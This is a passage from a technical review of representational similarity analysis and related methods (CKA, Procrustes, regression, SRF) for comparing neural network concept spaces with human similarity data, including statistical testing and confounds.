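Vectors for the same object differ in length across spaces. CATS Net has 20 numbers per object, an image classifier such as ResNet50 has 2,048, SPOSE has 49 or 66, and Binder has 65. RSA can still compare these spaces because it uses only the distances between objects within each space. With 332 objects, each object has 331 distances to the others, however many dimensions the space has. Sucholutsky and colleagues note that RSA can therefore be seen as converting two incompatible spaces into a common format, as well as measuring how alike they are.

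But researchers still have to choose how to calculate the distances. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, splits RSA into an inner function, which compares two objects within one space, and an outer function, which compares the two tables.

### Dot product, cosine and Pearson correlation

For two vectors x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ and lengths |x| and |y|, the usual inner functions are:

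- Dot product: x · y = Σ_f x_f y_f
- Cosine: x · y / (|x| |y|)
- Pearson correlation: Σ_f (x_f − x̄)(y_f − ȳ) / √(Σ_f (x_f − x̄)² × Σ_f (y_f − ȳ)²)

The cosine is the dot product with the effect of length removed. The Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's mean, so the two are equal when both means are zero, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out. Sparse, non-negative vectors like SPOSE's never have a mean of zero unless they are empty, and the measures can then disagree badly. Here are two invented ones:

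| Object | Animal | Outdoors | Tool | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| rake | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The dot product is 2 × 2 = 4. Both vectors have a length of √20, so the cosine is 4/20 = 0.2. For the Pearson correlation, we subtract the mean of 1.5 from every entry, which gives (2.5, 0.5, −1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 0.5, 2.5, −1.5). The products of matching entries add up to −5, and the squared entries of each vector add up to 11, so r = −5/11 ≈ −0.45. The horse and the rake are somewhat similar by the dot product and the cosine, but their Pearson correlation is negative.

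If we add dimensions on which both objects have a zero, the dot product and the cosine stay the same, but the Pearson correlation rises to 0 with nine dimensions and 0.17 with 49. The correlation counts properties that both objects lack as similarities, so it depends on how many irrelevant dimensions the space has.

The dot product can also rate two different items as more similar than two identical ones. In the earlier SPOSE example, the beetle was at (1, 1) and the bison at (2, 1), so their dot product was 3. An ant with the same values as the beetle would have a dot product of only 2 with it. The cosine with the beetle is 0.95 for the bison and 1 for the ant.

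SPOSE fits its vectors so that their dot products predict people's choices. Pearson distances between these vectors, which Guo and colleagues used, therefore don't reflect the similarities that SPOSE learned. This may make little difference over hundreds of objects, but it would be easy to check by building the SPOSE table once with dot products and once with Pearson distances.

### Centring, scaling and rotation

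The Pearson correlation subtracts the mean of each object's vector. Other methods subtract the mean of each dimension across all the objects, which has quite different effects. Suppose two objects have the Binder-style ratings (6, 1, 0) and (6, 0, 1), where the 6 is for vision. Their cosine is 36/37, or 0.97, almost entirely because they share a high vision rating. If these are the only objects, the dimension means are (6, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting them leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of −1. The straight-line distance is √2 before and after the subtraction, because moving every object by the same amount doesn't change it. After this kind of centring, the cosine between two objects also depends on which other objects are in the set.

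Researchers can also divide each dimension by its standard deviation so that all dimensions vary equally. This may be reasonable for Binder's attributes, because the ratings don't show how much each attribute should count, although overlapping attributes, such as the seven for hearing, would still count several times. For SPOSE, it would discard information that came from people's choices. According to Mahner and colleagues, SPOSE's highest-variance dimensions include food-related and animal-related ones, and its lowest-variance dimensions include "fluffy/soft" and "orange". Equal scaling would give all of these the same weight.

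*Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes another option, the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to noisy measurement channels. This is useful for brain recordings, and perhaps for Binder ratings, since raters agree more on some attributes than on others. It is less useful for network activations, which are usually identical each time the network processes the same image.

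Rotating all the vectors in a space together preserves their dot products, cosines and straight-line distances, but can change their Pearson correlations. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of −1. Rotating both clockwise by 60 degrees gives (0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, 0.5), which have a correlation of 1. If a network feeds its concept vectors into a linear layer, the layer's weights can cancel out any rotation of the vectors, so the network could work equally well with many different sets of axes and have a different Pearson RDM for each. For such a network, cosine or straight-line distance is a safer choice.

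*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) orders the options for the outer function by strictness. The straight-line distance between two RDMs requires the distances in them to match. The cosine allows one overall scale factor, the Pearson correlation also allows a constant offset, and a rank correlation requires only the same order. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) recommends Kendall's τ_A instead of Spearman's rank correlation if any model predicts the same distance for different pairs. Such ties are rare with 49 or 65 dimensions, but not with one or two.

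### Why small groups of attributes fail

Researchers sometimes compare a network with one group of Binder attributes at a time, as Guo and colleagues did for spatial, temporal and emotional attributes. Of the 14 domains, gustation, olfaction and cognition have only one attribute each, and the causal, drive and attention domains have two each. Pearson distance doesn't work for any of these six domains.

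With one attribute, an object's mean is its only value, so subtracting the mean leaves zero. The correlation is then 0/0, which is undefined.

With two attributes, subtracting the mean from (a, b) leaves ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). Every such vector points in one of two opposite directions, depending on whether a or b is larger. The correlation between two objects is therefore 1 or −1, and the Pearson distance is 0 or 2. If a and b are equal, it is undefined. These invented ratings are for the drive domain:

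| Object | Drive | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| bread | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| pillow | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| trophy | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The RDM records only which attribute is larger for each object. Bread and the pillow are at distance 0, although their ratings for needs differ by 3 points. The pillow and the trophy are at the maximum distance of 2, although their ratings differ by only 0.1, which could easily be noise.

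An RDM with only two values also limits the correlation with any network. If the objects split evenly, about half the pairs are at distance 0 and half at 2, and the highest possible Spearman correlation with an RDM that has no ties is about 0.87. If nine-tenths of the objects are on one side, the limit falls to about 0.67. So a lower correlation for the drive domain than for vision doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents drive less well.

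Larger groups have a milder version of the problem. The Pearson distance does not depend on a vector's average level or on its length after centring, so k attributes leave only k − 2 dimensions along which objects can differ. The 15 visual attributes leave 13, but the four temporal ones leave two. The cosine does not depend on length, so it is useless for a single attribute, where any two positive ratings have a cosine of 1. The straight-line distance depends on both level and length. For one attribute it is the difference between the two ratings, so it is the obvious choice for small domains.

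### Alternatives to RSA

Other methods compare the vectors more directly. Most of them adjust one space to fit the other, and the more they can adjust, the better they fit even when the spaces are unrelated. The table shows how many numbers each method can adjust when it fits a network with 20 or 2,048 dimensions to SPOSE's 49:

| Method | What it adjusts | 20 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
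| RSA | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Centred kernel alignment | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One-to-one matching | which dimensions form pairs | pairings only | pairings only |
| Reweighting | one weight per network dimension | 20 | 2,048 |
| Procrustes rotation | the orientation of the space | 770 | 99,127 |
| Linear regression | all weights and constants | 1,029 | 100,401 |

**Linear regression** predicts each SPOSE dimension as a weighted sum of the network's dimensions plus a constant. With 332 objects, 20 random numbers per object would explain about 6% of the variation in a SPOSE dimension by chance. With 2,048 per object, the regression has more weights than objects and can fit any values perfectly. So only accurate predictions for objects left out of the fitting are evidence of a match.

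The direction of prediction also matters. Predictions from CATS Net's 20 dimensions can vary in at most 20 independent ways, so they can't fully match SPOSE's 49 dimensions unless those are highly redundant. Predicting CATS Net from SPOSE doesn't have this limit.

Regression also needs a table of human features, whereas RSA needs only distances. *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* (Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson, 2025) objects that when researchers choose the features in advance, people may not use them to judge similarity. This objection applies to the Binder attributes but much less to SPOSE, which learned its dimensions from people's similarity choices.

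**Procrustes rotation** finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set of points as close as possible to the other. If the spaces have different numbers of dimensions, we add zeros to the shorter vectors. The method can't stretch a dimension, so it keeps the network's own weighting, which regression can change. A perfect fit means the straight-line distances between points are the same in both spaces. Many rotations are still possible, so researchers should test the fit on held-out objects here too.

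**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** doesn't fit anything. If X and Y hold the two sets of vectors, with one row per object and each dimension's mean subtracted, its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. This is the same as calculating the dot product between every pair of objects in each space, including each object with itself, and then taking the cosine between the two tables. Squaring favours dimensions that vary a lot. If both spaces share two dimensions, and one varies twice as widely as the other in both, it contributes 16 times as much to the numerator.

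Even without fitting, CKA gives unrelated spaces a positive score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this baseline grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of objects. For two spaces of independent random numbers, with p and q dimensions and n objects, the baseline is about √(pq / ((n + p)(n + q))). With 332 objects and SPOSE's 49 dimensions, it is 0.09 for a 20-dimensional network and 0.33 for a 2,048-dimensional one. The second network could therefore look far more human just because it has more dimensions. RSA avoids this bias because the correlation between two RDMs averages exactly zero over all possible shufflings of the objects.

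To correct CKA, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the objects in one space many times and find the score, τ, that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. They then rescale the unshuffled score, s, to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. If s is 0.50 and τ is 0.35, the corrected score is 0.23.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language models were, which seemed to show that better models converge on the same representation. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. The share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two spaces have in common still had a correlation of about 0.85 with capability after correction. The share expected by chance is only 10/(n − 1) for n items, whatever the number of dimensions. Two spaces can therefore agree on which items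 are neighbours without agreeing on the distances between them.

**Reweighting** keeps the network's dimensions but changes how much each one counts. Bavaresco and colleagues give the formula

S(A, B) = Σ_i w_i f_i(A) f_i(B)

where f_i(A) is object A's value on dimension i, and the weights w_i are chosen to predict people's similarity judgements. In earlier work that they review, reweighting raised R² for new pairs of vehicles from 0.51 to 0.58. Pruning, which removes some dimensions and leaves the rest unchanged, raised it from 0.61 to 0.75 for animals while keeping only 20% of the units in one layer of the image classifier VGG-19. The two gains come from different image sets, so they don't show that pruning is better.

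Bavaresco and colleagues then pruned a vision network separately for animals, fruits, vegetables, vehicles and furniture. The pruning kept different units for each category, and those units picked out different directions in the network's space. A network may therefore hold the information that people use to compare animals even if its raw distances match human judgments poorly, because those distances also reflect other information. A good match after reweighting is evidence that the network holds the relevant information, but not that it weights that information as people do.

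**One-to-one matching** correlates each network dimension with each human dimension across the objects and pairs up the most similar ones. With 20 network dimensions and 49 human ones, at least 29 human dimensions have no partner. Researchers can avoid this by letting several human dimensions share a partner, as Guo and colleagues do when they take the best match for each SPOSE dimension. But choosing the best of many correlations inflates the score. With 332 objects, two unrelated dimensions typically correlate at around 0.05, positive or negative, but the best of 20 would average about 0.10 and the best of 2,048 about 0.19. Gröger and colleagues recommend repeating the whole selection in every shuffle, so that the baseline includes the same inflation. Researchers can also match dimensions on half of the objects and correlate them on the other half, as Mahner and colleagues do to measure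 how reproducible dimensions are.

### Why distances don't determine the axes

A high RSA score can't show that a network has a "food" dimension, because rotating a space changes its axes but not its distances, as with the elephant and the mouse. The same is true of dot products. Let W be a table with one row per object and one column per dimension, so that WWᵀ contains all the dot products. If Q is a rotation, QQᵀ is the identity matrix, which leaves any table unchanged when multiplied by it. The rotated table WQ then has the dot products

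(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

A 49-dimensional space can be rotated through 1,176 independent angles without changing any similarity. To single out one set of axes, a method needs another requirement, such as SPOSE's rule that no value can be negative.

How much this rule helps depends on the objects. Suppose a spoon has 2 for metal and 1 for long, while a ladder has 1 for metal and 2 for long. Rotating both clockwise by 26.6 degrees moves the spoon to (2.24, 0) and the ladder to (1.79, 1.34). The dot product is still 4 and no value is negative, so both versions satisfy the rule, even though the spoon now has a nonzero value on only one dimension. If we add a coin at (1, 0), which is metal but not long, the same rotation moves it to (0.89, −0.45), which breaks the rule. A rope at (0, 1) would get a negative value if we rotated the other way. Non-negativity can therefore fix the axes when some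 objects have one property without the other, but it may not if the two properties nearly always occur together.

### Similarity-based representation factorization

Most ways of finding interpretable dimensions need a particular kind of data, such as the odd-one-out choices that SPOSE uses. Similarity-based representation factorization (SRF), which Mahner and colleagues published in May 2026, needs only a table of similarities. Researchers can therefore apply it to data from people, networks and brains, however many dimensions the original data has.

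SRF looks for a non-negative table W whose dot products reproduce the similarity table S. It minimises

½ Σ (S_ij − w_i · w_j)², where every value in W ≥ 0

and w_i is object i's row in W. The sum includes only the pairs for which there is a measured similarity, so missing pairs have no influence on the fit. Afterwards, the dot products provide estimates for them. Unlike SPOSE, SRF has no sparsity penalty.

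Mahner and colleagues calculate the similarity of two objects from odd-one-out choices as (c + 1)/(m + 2), where m is the number of trials that included both objects and c is the number of those trials in which people chose the third object as the odd one out. The added constants keep small counts from producing extreme values. If people chose the third object in five of eight trials, the similarity is 0.6.

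Network activations can be negative, so their dot products can be too. For these activations, Mahner and colleagues use the similarity exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the straight-line distance and σ is 0.4 times the median distance. Two objects at the median distance have a similarity of 0.04, compared with 0.46 at half that distance. The resulting dimensions therefore depend mostly on objects that are close together in the network's space.

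SRF chooses the number of dimensions by hiding some similarities and testing how well models with different numbers of dimensions predict them. But the visible similarities can determine the hidden ones. If there is only one dimension, for example, S₃₄ must equal S₁₃ × S₂₄ / S₁₂. A model with too many dimensions can reproduce this relation as well as a model with the right number, so the test doesn't penalise the extra dimensions. Mahner and colleagues avoid this by first removing enough similarities that the rest no longer determine the hidden ones.

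They tried SRF on the same 4.70 million choices behind the 66-dimension version of SPOSE:

| | SRF | SPOSE |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 35 | 66 |
| Accuracy on held-out choices | 63.97% | 64.12% |
| Correlation with measured similarities of 48 objects | 0.90 | 0.90 (49-dimension version) |

SRF's accuracy is 89% of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling, and SPOSE's is less than half a percentage point higher on that scale. SRF does this even though it uses only how often each pair of objects stayed together, and never the third object in a trial. The pairwise counts must therefore contain nearly all the information that SPOSE uses to predict choices. But their similar accuracy doesn't show that either SRF's 35 dimensions or SPOSE's 66 are the right ones.

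#### Simulations with missing similarities

Mahner and colleagues also generated artificial similarities from known dimensions. SRF recovered the dimensions well when each object had only a few of them, and moderate noise had little effect. It did worse when every object had some of every dimension, as the spoon and ladder example would suggest. It also found the true number of dimensions more accurately than two standard methods, the scree test and parallel analysis.

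They then deleted some of the similarities and compared SRF's predictions of the missing values with two alternatives, the median similarity and an average over the most similar objects. SRF's predictions were better at nearly all levels of missing data. Filling in the gaps before running SRF also gave worse dimensions than leaving them empty.

However, these simulations favour SRF in two ways. The artificial similarities were dot products of non-negative vectors, as SRF assumes, and the missing ones were chosen at random. But when an object is missing from a collection, all its similarities there are missing too, and objects are rarely missing at random. SRF also can't place an object that has no recorded similarities to other objects.

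#### Detecting a single property

SRF can also test whether a particular property, such as being an animal, affects a similarity table. In the simulations with SPOSE dimensions described earlier, it detected weak properties that RSA often missed. RSA compares each property with the full table, where every other property acts as noise, while SRF compares it with the closest-matching dimension.

In each of 1,000 rounds, Mahner and colleagues drew 50 objects and five dimensions from SPOSE, added noise to the similarities and counted how often SRF and RSA each detected the properties present. SRF detected them at considerably higher noise levels than RSA. Its advantage was smaller in another simulation with four independent properties. To keep the test fair, the researchers matched dimensions to properties without using the object they were testing, and repeated the matching in every shuffle.

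But they also gave SRF the true number of dimensions, which researchers don't know for real data, so its advantage in practice may be smaller. RSA could probably also do better if researchers fitted several property tables at once instead of testing each alone. Still, a low RSA correlation for a property like "orange" is weak evidence that a network doesn't represent colour.

### The number of dimensions depends on the method and the data

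Using SRF, Mahner and colleagues found anywhere from 2 to 268 dimensions in eight sets of data:

| Data | Items | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements of faces, bodies and objects | 92 | 2 |
| People's similarity ratings of varied images | 120 | 6 |
| People's similarity ratings of animals | 120 | 10 |
| People's odd-one-out choices (THINGS) | 1,854 | 35 |
| Activations of CLIP, a vision-language model | 1,854 | 40 |
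| Recordings from a monkey's visual cortex | 1,854 | 78 |
| Brain scans of one person viewing scenes | 9,841 | 78 |
| People's word associations | 8,647 | 268 |

The number of dimensions reflects how many items there are, how varied they are and how precisely researchers measured them. It doesn't show that people have only two ways of comparing faces, bodies and objects, or that monkeys understand objects in more ways than people do. Describing the animals took more dimensions than describing the varied images, perhaps because a few broad differences dominate when the images have little in common.

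The method matters just as much, since the same choices give 66 dimensions with SPOSE and 35 with SRF. Mahner and colleagues argue that choosing somewhat too many or too few dimensions does little harm, because their lower bound on the resulting error grows slowly and is about 3% for 66 dimensions instead of 35. But a lower bound only rules out smaller errors, so the true error could be much larger. They also warn that surplus dimensions can fit noise and still look meaningful. A person can probably name almost any group of thirty images, so a convincing label doesn't show that a dimension is real.

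CATS Net's 20 dimensions are a design choice, and its space could still share most of its structure with a 49-dimensional human space. A fairer comparison of dimension counts would apply one method to both the network and people, using the same objects. SRF gives similar counts for CLIP (40) and people's choices (35), but the dimensions themselves may still differ.

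## What a correlation between two spaces can and cannot show

Suppose a network's RDM has a Spearman correlation of 0.3 with SPOSE's over 332 objects. The usual formula for the significance of a correlation assumes independent observations, but the 54,946 pairs are not independent, since each object belongs to 331 of them. The distances also limit each other. If a cat is close to a dog and the dog is close to a wolf, the cat can't be very far from the wolf.

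### Testing against chance

The Mantel test avoids this problem by shuffling objects instead of pairs. It leaves the network's RDM unchanged and randomly reassigns the object names in the human one, so the row and column for "cat" might now be labelled "hammer". The distances still fit together, but they belong to the wrong objects. The test recalculates the correlation after each shuffle, for thousands of shuffles. If R out of N shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (R + 1)/(N + 1). *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* uses 5,000 shuffles. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the procedure stimulus-label randomisation.

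The cat, dog, hammer and truck from the first example had a correlation of 0.94. There are only 24 ways to assign four names, so we can try them all. Two of them give 0.94 or more: the correct assignment and the one that swaps cat with dog. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.08, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. If we wrongly treated the six pairs as independent, 6 of their 720 possible orderings would match at least this well, giving a p-value of 0.008.

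With hundreds of objects, even very weak correlations are significant. The threshold depends on how much the objects differ in their average distance from all the others. If these differences make up 10% of the variation in each RDM, shuffling 332 objects gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.007, and anything above roughly 0.01 is significant. If they make up 30%, the threshold rises to about 0.03. At a correlation of 0.03, the ranks in one RDM account for only about 0.1% of the variation in the other's ranks.

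*Statistical inference on representational geometries*, by Kriegeskorte and other developers of RSA, calls beating chance a "low bar". Objects that look alike tend to be close together in almost any representation, so very different systems usually have positively correlated RDMs. A significant result mainly shows that both systems contain some information about the objects.

### What to compare the correlation with

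Researchers can compare the correlation with the noise ceiling. When every participant has an RDM, researchers can estimate the ceiling's lower bound by correlating each person's RDM with the average of everyone else's. Including that person in the average gives the upper bound. SPOSE has no individual RDMs because each worker judged only a tiny share of the triplets. Researchers could instead split the choices in half, fit SPOSE to each half and correlate the two RDMs.

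The noise ceiling measures how reliable one kind of human data is, but not how much the result depends on how researchers asked people. For that, we need the correlation between two human references on the same objects, such as SPOSE and the rated Binder vectors. If these correlated at only 0.4, a network that correlated with SPOSE at 0.35 would match it nearly as well as the Binder vectors do. If they correlated at 0.8, the same network would look much less human. Stoinski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between spaces from photographs and from nouns, but this is probably too high a standard for Binder, because both of their spaces came from odd-one-out choices. A network could also exceed the agreement between two references by weighting properties as people do in one particular task, so that agreement isn't a ceiling.

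Researchers also need to know whether rival models do as well, but the best-scoring model isn't always the right one. Avitan and Golan (2025) showed this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They took 20 vision networks and fitted a linear transformation of each one's activations to people's choices from THINGS. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial choices, about as inconsistent as real ones, and refitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch. The network that generated the choices should have predicted them best, but it did so less than half the time with 100,000 triplets and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time.

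The mistakes were systematic, and one version of CLIP was often picked as the best match for choices that another network had generated. Reducing every network to 500 dimensions, so that each transformation had the same number of weights, didn't help. Much of the problem came from the fitting itself, which moved the networks' geometries toward the human one and made them harder to tell apart. With less fitting, the networks were easier to identify but worse at predicting people's choices.

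Ordinary RSA involves no fitting, so it should suffer less from this. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* simulated brain scans from one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and used RSA to identify the layer. A wrong layer scored significantly higher than the right one in only 0.3% of simulations that varied both the participants and the images. Avitan and Golan's figure isn't directly comparable because it counts every error, not just the significant ones. Both studies also included the correct answer among the candidates, whereas when researchers compare networks with people, even the best candidate may be quite unlike a person.

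### What a significant result generalises to

A significance test treats something as a random sample, and its result applies only to more of the same:

| What the test treats as a sample | What the result should also hold for |
|---|---|
| Objects | New objects chosen in the same way |
| Participants | New people judging the same objects |
| Copies of a network | New copies trained in the same way |

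Using the wrong row can cause serious errors. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes simulations with two models that were equally good over 1,000 items. Each simulated experiment used a smaller sample of items, on which one model happened to do better. Tests that treated only the participants as a sample wrongly found a difference in up to 60% of experiments, instead of the intended 5%. Adding participants made this worse, because the test could then more reliably detect the chance difference between the models on those items.

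To generalise to both new people and new objects, researchers can resample both. But simply doing this counts measurement noise three times. If V_p, V_o and V_b are the variances of the score when a program resamples participants, objects and both, a better estimate is

V = 2(V_p + V_o) − V_b

In the simulations, this worked well with at least 20 participants and 40 objects. Sometimes there are no new items to generalise to, as in a study of finger movements that covers all five fingers.

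Suppose researchers train 30 copies of one network from different random starts, using the same training images and the same backbone, an already trained network that turns images into features. The copies' correlations with a human RDM average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard error is 0.02/√30, or about 0.004, so the average is more than 50 standard errors above zero.

The result from these 30 copies is excellent evidence that another copy would also have a positive correlation on these objects, but very little evidence about other networks. If the backbone groups objects partly by background, all 30 copies may do so, and if the training images have some peculiarity, every copy has learned from it. Training 300 copies would make the p-value smaller but wouldn't extend the conclusion to other networks. To learn about networks in general, researchers would have to vary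 the backbone, the training data and the task. Even then, the available networks aren't a random sample of all possible networks.

### Why averaging copies raises the correlation

Researchers often average the copies' RDMs before comparing them with people's. This can greatly raise the correlation without making any single copy more like people.

To see by how much, convert each copy's distances to ranks and rescale them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r be the copies' mean correlation with the human RDM and a their mean correlation with each other. Averaging k copies leaves the covariance with the human RDM at r, but reduces the variance from 1 to (1 + (k − 1)a)/k, because differences between the copies partly cancel out. Dividing r by the new standard deviation gives

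r_average = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)a))

If r is 0.20, a is 0.25 and k is 30, the multiplier is √(30/8.25), or 1.91, and the correlation rises to 0.38. With unlimited copies, it would reach 0.20/√0.25 = 0.40. If a, the agreement between copies, were 0.8 instead, averaging 30 copies would raise the correlation only to 0.22.

Averaging the copies is legitimate because it removes differences caused by their random starts and keeps what they have in common. But the 0.38 describes the averaged geometry, which none of the 30 networks has. Comparing this average with a single copy of a rival network would also be unfair. Researchers can avoid both problems by also reporting r and a, and by averaging the same number of copies of each network.

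### How different systems can share a geometry

Two systems can produce a large correlation and a tiny p-value while relying on different properties of objects. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* with systems they know to be different.

Their simplest example has 100 points in a plane. One system compares points by the straight-line distance between them, and the other by the angle between their directions from the origin. When the points form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart by either measure, so the two similarity tables are highly correlated. When the same two systems compare points clustered around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the correlation is low, because the clusters are just as far apart in distance but lie in the same direction.

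Dujmović and colleagues then trained copies of VGG-16 to sort photographs into ten categories, one on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a correlation of over 0.90 with the distances between categories in the ordinary network. The network trained with the pixel classified photographs perfectly when the pixel was present and close to chance when it was absent, so it had learned almost nothing about the objects. Yet on photographs with the pixel, its RDM matched the ordinary network's about as well as another ordinary network's would. The match was much worse when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances.

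They got a similar result with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The recordings covered 3,200 images in eight categories. Networks that relied on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels matched the monkeys' RDM as well as networks that had learned from the objects did. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, a supplement to an earlier version of the paper, gives a p-value of 0.38 for the difference.

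These demonstrations are rather artificial. The researchers placed the pixels and patches by copying the geometry they wanted to match, and the monkeys never saw the patches. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain pixels or patches arranged this way.

The last demonstration is more worrying because the researchers chose the pixel positions using only the image categories, without any brain data. The images showed human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The researchers put the pixels for living things near each other and away from those for other objects, with the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels still matched the RDM of the human inferior temporal cortex about as well as ordinary networks did (p = 0.65 for the difference). With random positions, the match was significantly worse.

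A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of network matched equally well. But a rough match is enough for the argument, and many real properties vary with the same broad categories. Animals differ from tools in outline, texture and colour, and usually appear against different backgrounds in photographs. A network that sorted photographs by background could therefore separate animals from tools and get a positive correlation with SPOSE.

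Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found this kind of confound in real data. When networks predicted recordings from the monkey inferior temporal cortex, a good part of their success came from the backgrounds of the images. The study measured predictions of neural activity, so it doesn't show how much backgrounds raise correlations between RDMs. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstrations don't show that confounds explain any published result. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they argue that image sets in current use probably contain confounds.

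Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, had 16 people arrange 92 pictures on a screen by similarity. They compared these arrangements with each layer they examined in AlexNet and VGG-16, and with a model built from category names, such as "face" and "animal", that other people had given the pictures. They fitted weights for all the models and tested them on pictures left out of the fitting. The category model alone predicted the similarity judgments better than any of those layers, and adding a layer to it did not improve the predictions.

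This is now mostly of historical interest, since the two networks date from 2012 and 2014. The task may also have favoured categories, because all but one of the participants said they arranged the pictures by category. But comparing a network with a table of categories is still useful for newer networks. If the table matches human judgements as well as the network does, the network's correlation gives no reason to think that it captures anything finer than categories.

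### How defenders of RSA reply

One defence is that a geometry is worth comparing for its own sake. As Dujmović and colleagues describe it, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen argue that an RDM usefully leaves out how information is spread over individual neurons, because later stages of the brain can often read the information out however it is spread. Dujmović and colleagues accept this, but object that an RDM also leaves out which properties of the objects produced the distances. You need that information to tell whether a network recognises objects by shape or by how shiny they are.

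Some philosophers would answer that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, so two systems with the same geometry represent the world in the same way by definition. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore rejected a similar view in the 1990s. In their example, one person represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, while another represents it as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people think of it differently. Even if relations are all that matter, two systems may have similar geometries for one set of objects and different ones for another.

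A more practical defence is that nobody should draw strong conclusions from a single correlation. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends comparing each model with alternatives and with the noise ceiling. Dujmović and colleagues don't want to abandon RSA either. They think it works well when each RDM stands for a clear hypothesis, for example that a brain area responds to brightness. They object to inferring a shared mechanism when both RDMs come from complex systems and nobody knows which properties matter.

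So the two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. RSA can support a claim that a network and people arrange a given set of objects similarly. A claim that they do so for the same reasons needs further evidence. Comparing the network with rival models provides that evidence only if one of the rivals represents the confound. Others are more critical of RSA. Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA can't settle which mechanism a brain uses, partly because the answer depends on the similarity measure. In *Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles*, Ramirez (2026) rejects RSA as a general principle for combining evidence.

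### Controls for categories and other confounds

The simplest control is to compute the correlation separately within categories. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, did this for activity in the human inferior temporal cortex and people's similarity judgements of 96 pictures:

| Pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|
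| All | 0.39 |
| Two animate objects | 0.34 |
| Two inanimate objects | 0.19 |
| One of each | −0.16 |

The division between animate and inanimate objects can't explain the positive correlations within each group. Mur and colleagues also found positive correlations within narrower groups, including faces and bodies. But the overall correlation doesn't show the lack of agreement about which animate objects are closest to which inanimate ones.

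Partial correlation removes the effect of categories while keeping all the pairs. Researchers make a category RDM, with 0 for pairs in the same category and 1 for pairs in different categories, then use the formula given earlier for word embeddings. In the invented set with equal numbers of animals and tools, two spaces that agreed only on the division between animals and tools correlated at 0.75. Each would correlate with the category RDM at √0.75, or about 0.87. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.75 − √0.75 × √0.75 = 0, which is correct because the spaces have nothing else in common.

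This control removes only what the researchers thought to include. A table that separates animals from tools doesn't account for the difference between birds and fish, or for backgrounds. As with word embeddings, the control can also remove too much, since categories are part of how people organise objects. It makes sense to report the correlation with and without the control.

An untrained copy of a network, with the same architecture but random weights, helps to show what comes from learning. If the copy's RDM matches people's nearly as well as the trained network's does, the match probably comes from simple properties of the images that survive almost any processing. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, separated the contribution of training from that of reweighting in nine networks.

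This comparison is less useful for a network that learns one vector per category. Before training, those vectors are random, so their expected correlation with any human RDM is zero. A higher correlation after training shows only that the network learned something. A stricter test compares the learned vectors with the backbone's features, averaged over each category's images. If those features match the human RDM just as well, the learned vectors may simply have inherited their geometry from the backbone.

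None of these controls works well if two properties nearly always occur together in the chosen objects. Most things that are alive also move and look like animals or plants, so ordinary photographs can't show which property matters. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues (2022) therefore chose pictures to separate being alive, looking like an animal, moving, having agency and being unpredictable. They asked one group of people to name objects with different combinations of these properties, and another to rate 300 pictures on all five. A program then searched for the set of 128 pictures across which the properties were least correlated.

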